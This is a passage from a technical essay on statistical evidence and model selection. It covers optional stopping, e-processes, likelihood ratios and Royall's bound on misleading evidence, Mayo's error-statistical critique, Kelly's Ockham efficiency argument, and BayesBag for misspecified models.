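The switch criterion's main advantage over Hannan–Quinn is that it tolerates optional stopping, where the analyst checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look convincing. If M0 is a single distribution and is true, the probability that the switch ratio ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. Bayes factors have the same guarantee, but they are less sensitive to small effects. AIC can't provide it at any fixed threshold, because z² eventually exceeds every constant.

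The guarantee weakens when M0 has parameters of its own. Van der Pas and Grünwald simulated 1,000 long data sets in each of several settings. With N(0,1) as the null model, the ratio wrongly exceeded 20 at some point in 1.5% of the data sets. It did so in about 15% when the null model had an unknown mean and the true mean was 3.5 prior standard deviations from the prior's centre.

They left open how to protect against optional stopping for every distribution in such a null model. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) partly answers this with e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that stay valid under every distribution in the null model no matter when the analyst stops. An analyst can switch from one e-process to another more than once, and can choose when to switch after seeing the data, and the result is still an e-process. The analyst doesn't have to design the new e-process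 until the switch. How small an effect the combined test can detect still depends on which e-processes the analyst chooses.

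## Whether a faster rate is a reason to prefer a rule

Dawid and Musio rejected the batch version of their score because it isn't consistent. Grazian and colleagues objected that consistency is "not a highly compelling argument for the layperson", since it doesn't help anyone calibrate a score or choose one. Dawid and Musio replied that they find consistency compelling, but that whether someone does is probably "a very personal matter".

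Grazian and colleagues are right that consistency leaves most of the choice open. It rules out the batch score, but for N(0,1) against N(0,4) it allows both the log score and the Hyvärinen score, even though the latter needs 1.8 times as much data. Convergence rates distinguish such rules, but whether they give us a reason to prefer the faster one depends on what we want from evidence. *E-values as statistical evidence* describes three traditions. Likelihoodists and Bayesians typically want consistency, which the paper defines by the limit alone, while those in the error-probability tradition mainly want a bound on how often a method goes wrong.

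### How often a likelihood ratio misleads

Likelihoodists hold that data support one distribution over another if the data are more probable under the first, and that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly they support it. This is the law of likelihood, and its best-known defenders include the statistician Richard Royall and the philosopher Elliott Sober. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, they think statisticians should report likelihoods and leave prior probabilities to the reader.

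*The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) notes that repeated sampling has no role in the pure form of this theory. Royall nevertheless studied how often evidence misleads, meaning how often the likelihood ratio favours the wrong distribution by a factor of k or more. The probability of this is at most 1/k.

Suppose P is true, and let p and q be the densities of the whole data set under P and Q. Wherever q/p is at least k, p is at most q/k. The probability of getting such a data set under P is therefore at most 1/k times the probability under Q, which can't exceed one, so it is at most 1/k. This bound holds for any n and any pair of distributions.

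The same bound holds if we check the ratio after every measurement and stop as soon as it reaches k. We can group the possible data streams by the sample size at which the ratio first reaches k. At that sample size, the density under P is at most 1/k times the density under Q. Each stream belongs to at most one group, so the groups' probabilities under Q add up to at most one, and their probabilities under P add up to at most 1/k. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

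For normal distributions, Royall found a much lower maximum for a single look at the data. Let d = θ√n, the distance between N(0,1) and N(θ,1) in standard errors. If N(0,1) is true and θ is positive, the likelihood ratio favours N(θ,1) by k or more when

z ≥ (log k)/d + d/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at d = √(2·log k), where it also equals √(2·log k). The probability of misleading evidence is therefore at most the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds √(2·log k). This is 2.1% for k = 8 and 0.4% for k = 32, compared with general bounds of 12.5% and 3.1%. Blume and Choi (2017), in *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints*, describe 8 and 32 as conventional benchmarks for where evidence gradually shifts from weak to moderate and from moderate to strong.

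The table shows what happens when N(0,1) is true, the alternative is N(0.5,1) and k = 8.

| n | Ratio of 8 or more for N(0.5,1) | Ratio below 8 in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5% | 94% |
| 17 | 2.1% | 47% |
| 50 | 0.9% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.006% | 0.05% |

Very small samples rarely give misleading evidence because they rarely give strong evidence of any kind. *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior* reports the same pattern for Bayes factors, where more than 99% fall between 1/10 and 10 with ten people in each of two groups and no real effect.

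Checking the likelihood ratio after every measurement raises the risk that it will at some point favor the wrong distribution by a factor of at least 8. By Blume and Choi's approximation, this happens in about 9% of data streams in this example, however long they run, which is still below the bound of 12.5%.

A likelihoodist therefore doesn't need a fast rate for protection against misleading evidence, because the bound holds at every sample size. A larger sample raises the chance of getting strong evidence, and Lele's optimality result favours the likelihood ratio on that measure. Following Royall, *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) recommends using probabilities of misleading evidence only to plan experiments. Once the data are in, the likelihood ratio contains all the relevant evidence. On this view, a fast rate is a reason to collect a larger sample or to choose an experiment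 that separates the distributions better, but it doesn't make an observed ratio of 8 stronger evidence.

The bound is also less informative about M0 and M1 than it seems. M1 has no single likelihood until we assign weights to the values of θ. Strict likelihoodists consider such weights too subjective, so they would compare M0 with each value of θ separately and give no overall verdict. If we average over the prior N(0,1), the Bayes factor wrongly favours M1 by a factor of 8 or more in at most 12.5% of samples from M0. But the corresponding bound for M1 holds only on average over the prior. For example, with θ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the Bayes factor favours M0 by a factor of 8 or more in 89% of samples.

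### Alternatives chosen after seeing the data

The 1/k bound assumes that we choose both distributions before seeing the data. In Royall's example, someone draws the ace of diamonds from a shuffled deck. This draw has probability one if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and 1/52 if the deck is normal, so by the law of likelihood it favours the trick deck by a factor of 52. Any other card would have favoured some other trick deck just as strongly, so we can always get a factor of 52 if we choose the trick deck after seeing the card.

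If we name the ace of diamonds before drawing, a normal deck produces this misleading ratio with probability 1/52, the maximum the bound allows, but if we name the card after drawing it, every draw produces the ratio. Royall accepted that the draw is strong evidence for the trick deck. He thought people find this disturbing because they confuse evidence with belief, and that they still believe the deck is normal because trick decks have a low prior probability.

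Deborah Mayo, in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, thinks this response relies too much on the reader's prior beliefs. A researcher who finds no overall effect might search through subgroups until one gives an impressive result. The hypothesis about that subgroup could be quite plausible, so a low prior may not protect us from being misled. It would also have the same prior and the same likelihood if the researcher had named it in advance. Mayo says the search still weakens the evidence because it makes a good fit easy to find even when the hypothesis is false.

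Averaging solves the card example without error probabilities. If we spread the prior evenly over the 52 trick decks, together they give every card a probability of 1/52, the same as a normal deck. The Bayes factor is then one, so the draw is no evidence of a trick deck. The marginal likelihood of M1 corrects for the choice of θ in the same way. But this works only if we average over all the alternatives the researcher would have considered, and a published report may not list them.

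Blume and Choi think the danger is manageable for a single parameter. If the analyst looks at the data once, the best-fitting positive θ beats zero by a factor of 8 in 2.1% of samples from M0, or 4.1% if θ can have either sign. In a trial of up to 500 patients, the analyst might check the results after every patient from the 50th onwards and pick the best-fitting beneficial effect each time. Their formula gives a 5.6% chance of reaching a ratio of 20 in such a trial when there is no effect. But with no limit on the sample size, a false alternative eventually reaches any fixed ratio, for the same reason that AIC keeps returning to the wrong model.

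### The data in hand

Many Bayesians go further than Royall and question whether error rates matter once we have the data. An error rate averages over all the samples we could have drawn, but we drew only one. The observed data affect the posterior probability only through their likelihoods, so what a rule would have done with other data seems irrelevant.

*Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (Mayo-Wilson and Saraf, 2020) defends a version of this view in which evidence for a hypothesis is whatever would make everyone with permissible prior beliefs more confident in it. The paper shows that this version implies the stopping rule principle, under which the reason for ending an experiment doesn't affect the evidence.

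Suppose, for example, that a coin gives eight heads and two tails, with a tail on the last toss. The experimenter might have planned to toss it ten times or to stop at the second tail. The likelihood of any bias is the same under both plans, so the posterior is too. But a fair coin gives at least eight heads 5.5% of the time under the first plan and 2.0% under the second, so a test at the 5% level would reject fairness only under the second plan.

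Bayesians can give the Bayes factor a meaning that doesn't depend on the sample size. If M0 and M1 are true equally often and the prior correctly describes the effects under M1, then M0 is true for one in nine of the samples with a Bayes factor of 8 for M1, whether n is 10 or 10,000. *Toward evidence-based medical statistics* recommends the Bayes factor to medical researchers because it separates the strength of evidence from long-run behaviour.

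This is a good answer for someone who believes the prior and so has no reason to change it to get a faster rate. But many analysts use a default prior that nobody believes, and the Hyvärinen score gives no posterior probability of a model. Analysts who use either one are choosing a procedure, so it's reasonable to ask how often that procedure errs.

Bayesians also need error rates before they collect data. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* points out that we can better limit the probability of misleading evidence when the hypotheses' predictions differ more. Researchers can use that probability to choose a design and sample size, then interpret the result using only the Bayes factor.

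### What a verdict shows

Mayo thinks error probabilities measure how capable a method was of exposing a mistake, and so how well the present data support the conclusion, not just how the method performs in the long run. In *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), she says that anyone assessing a likelihood ratio against M0 must ask how probable such a ratio would be if M0 were true.

In the running example, suppose BIC selects M0 at n = 100. If θ were 0.5, BIC would have selected M1 in 99.8% of samples, so the result is good evidence that the effect isn't that large. But it is only weak evidence against θ = 0.1, because BIC would still have selected M0 in 87% of samples at that value. Someone who knew only that BIC is consistent couldn't tell these two cases apart.

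A posterior distribution for θ would also distinguish them. With the prior N(0,1) and a sample mean of zero, for example, values near 0.1 remain plausible under M1 and values near 0.5 don't. A selection can therefore be interpreted with a posterior as well as with error probabilities. But error probabilities are also available for rules that have no posterior, and they show the effect of searching through many alternatives.

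Even on Mayo's view, what matters is the error probability at the actual sample size. A rate is useful only as a guide to that probability, and it can be a poor guide. Sclove's version of BIC has the same polynomial rate as BIC, but at n = 100 it overfits about seven times as often. An error statistician would therefore trust a selection of M1 by BIC more than one by Sclove's version, only because the constants differ.

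### Converging without needless reversals

A consistent rule can behave very strangely in the short run. A rule that selected M1 for the first million measurements, whatever the data, and then followed BIC would still be consistent. *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, by the philosophers Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly, concludes that convergence in the limit is too weak to justify any principle for the short run. They also require a method to reach the truth as directly as possible.

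Kelly (2005) uses this idea in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* to defend Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler theories. Suppose an effect becomes visible only in a large enough sample. A scientist who starts with M0 and waits for an effect to appear changes theory at most once. A scientist who starts with M1 without having seen an effect must eventually switch to M0 if none appears, because otherwise she would never find the truth when M0 is true. A very small effect could then emerge and force her back to M1. In the worst case, starting with the complex theory takes two changes instead of one.

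The argument doesn't assume that the simple theory is more likely to be true. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* extends the argument to methods whose choices involve chance.

With noisy data, no rule can guarantee against reversals, but we can ask whether a rule's chance of being right ever falls as the sample grows. Genin calls a method α-progressive if this chance never falls by more than α. According to his *Dissertation Abstract*, he gives general conditions under which progressive tests exist.

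BIC does badly by this standard in small samples. If θ = 0.1, it selects M1 in 41% of samples at n = 2, 10% at n = 40 and 50% at about n = 650. At n = 2 the threshold is so low that BIC often selects the right model because of noise, and most of these lucky selections disappear as the threshold rises. For extremely small effects, the chance of selecting M1 falls almost to zero before it rises again.

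Adding 3.84 to BIC's threshold keeps any such fall below five percentage points, because the rule then overfits at most 5% of the time from the first measurement on. But the stricter rule needs 29 measurements to detect θ = 0.5 in half of all samples, whereas BIC needs 9.

Kelly and Genin therefore give a reason to demand real evidence before leaving M0, even when the sample is small, but not much reason to prefer a faster rule. A rule that ignored the data and stayed with M0 for the first million measurements would reverse itself no more often than one that detected a large effect after ten.

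### If every candidate is wrong

The 1/k bound and the calibration of Bayes factors both assume that one of the candidate models is true. Taper and colleagues argue that scientists almost always have to guess their models to some degree. They compare the ideal gas law to the likelihood principle, according to which the likelihood contains all the evidence about a model's parameters. In their view, the principle is instructive as a limiting case but doesn't cover what happens when the model is wrong.

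In the earlier example, the candidates are N(0.5,1) and N(−0.5,1), but the data come from N(0,1). Both candidates are equally wrong, yet in a large sample one of them usually gets nearly all the posterior probability, depending on the sign of z. As measurements accumulate, the sum of the data keeps crossing zero, and the posterior keeps moving between near certainty in one model and near certainty in the other.

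In 1966 Robert Berk showed that the posterior typically doesn't settle on a single model when several fit the truth equally well. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) derives the limiting distribution. With two equally wrong models whose log likelihoods differ, the posterior probability of either approaches 1 in half of all samples and 0 in the other half. The bound on misleading evidence doesn't hold here. At n = 10,000, the likelihood ratio favours one of the two models by a factor of at least 32 in 97% of samples, although neither is closer to the truth.

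Exact ties are unlikely in practice, but near ties cause the same problem in finite samples. If the data come from N(0.005,1), then N(0.5,1) is slightly closer to the truth, and as Dennis and colleagues stress, the likelihood ratio will eventually favour the closer model. But with 10,000 measurements, it still favours the other model in 31% of samples, usually overwhelmingly. Reducing this error to 1% takes about 216,000 measurements, compared with 22 if N(0.5,1) were exactly true. A rate calculated by assuming that one model is true can therefore be far too optimistic. When no model is true, different scores may also converge on different candidates.

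Huggins and Miller note that biologists have met this problem when reconstructing evolutionary trees. Their remedy is to average the posterior over resampled data sets, a method called BayesBag:

1. Draw M observations at random from the n in the data, with replacement.
2. Compute the posterior probability of each model as if these were the real data.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and average the probabilities.

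The resampled data sets vary about as much as new samples would, so the average shows whether the model's lead is larger than sampling noise. Huggins and Miller suggest M = n^0.95 as a default, or n^0.75 if the models are likely to be badly wrong and data are plentiful. The table shows the method's results for the exact tie at n = 10,000.

| Method | Probability of N(0.5,1) when z = 1 | Samples in which either model exceeds 99% |
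|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | Almost 100% | 96% |
| BayesBag, M = 10,000 | 84% | 2% |
| BayesBag, M = 6,310 (n^0.95) | 79% | 0.3% |
| BayesBag, M = 1,000 (n^0.75) | 62% | Almost none |

Huggins and Miller prove that, in the limit, the averaged probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one if M = n. It approaches one half if M grows more slowly than n but faster than √n.

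Splitting the weight more evenly between the two candidates can also improve forecasts. Either candidate alone has an expected log score 0.125 worse per measurement than the true N(0,1), while an equal mixture of the two is about 0.012 worse. Ordinary Bayesian averaging loses this advantage because it puts nearly all its weight on one model.

When one candidate is true, BayesBag is somewhat too cautious. Suppose N(0.5,1) is true, n = 20 and the sample mean is exactly 0.5. The ordinary posterior gives the true model a probability of 99.995%, and BayesBag with M = n gives it about 98%. For M0 and M1 at n = 10,000 with a sample mean of zero, the probability of M1 is 1.0% under the ordinary posterior and about 2.4% under BayesBag. BayesBag hardly changes the selections in this example, because with M = n the averaged probability of M1 passes one half at nearly the same value of z as the ordinary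 posterior probability. The rule is therefore not much slower to find a true model.
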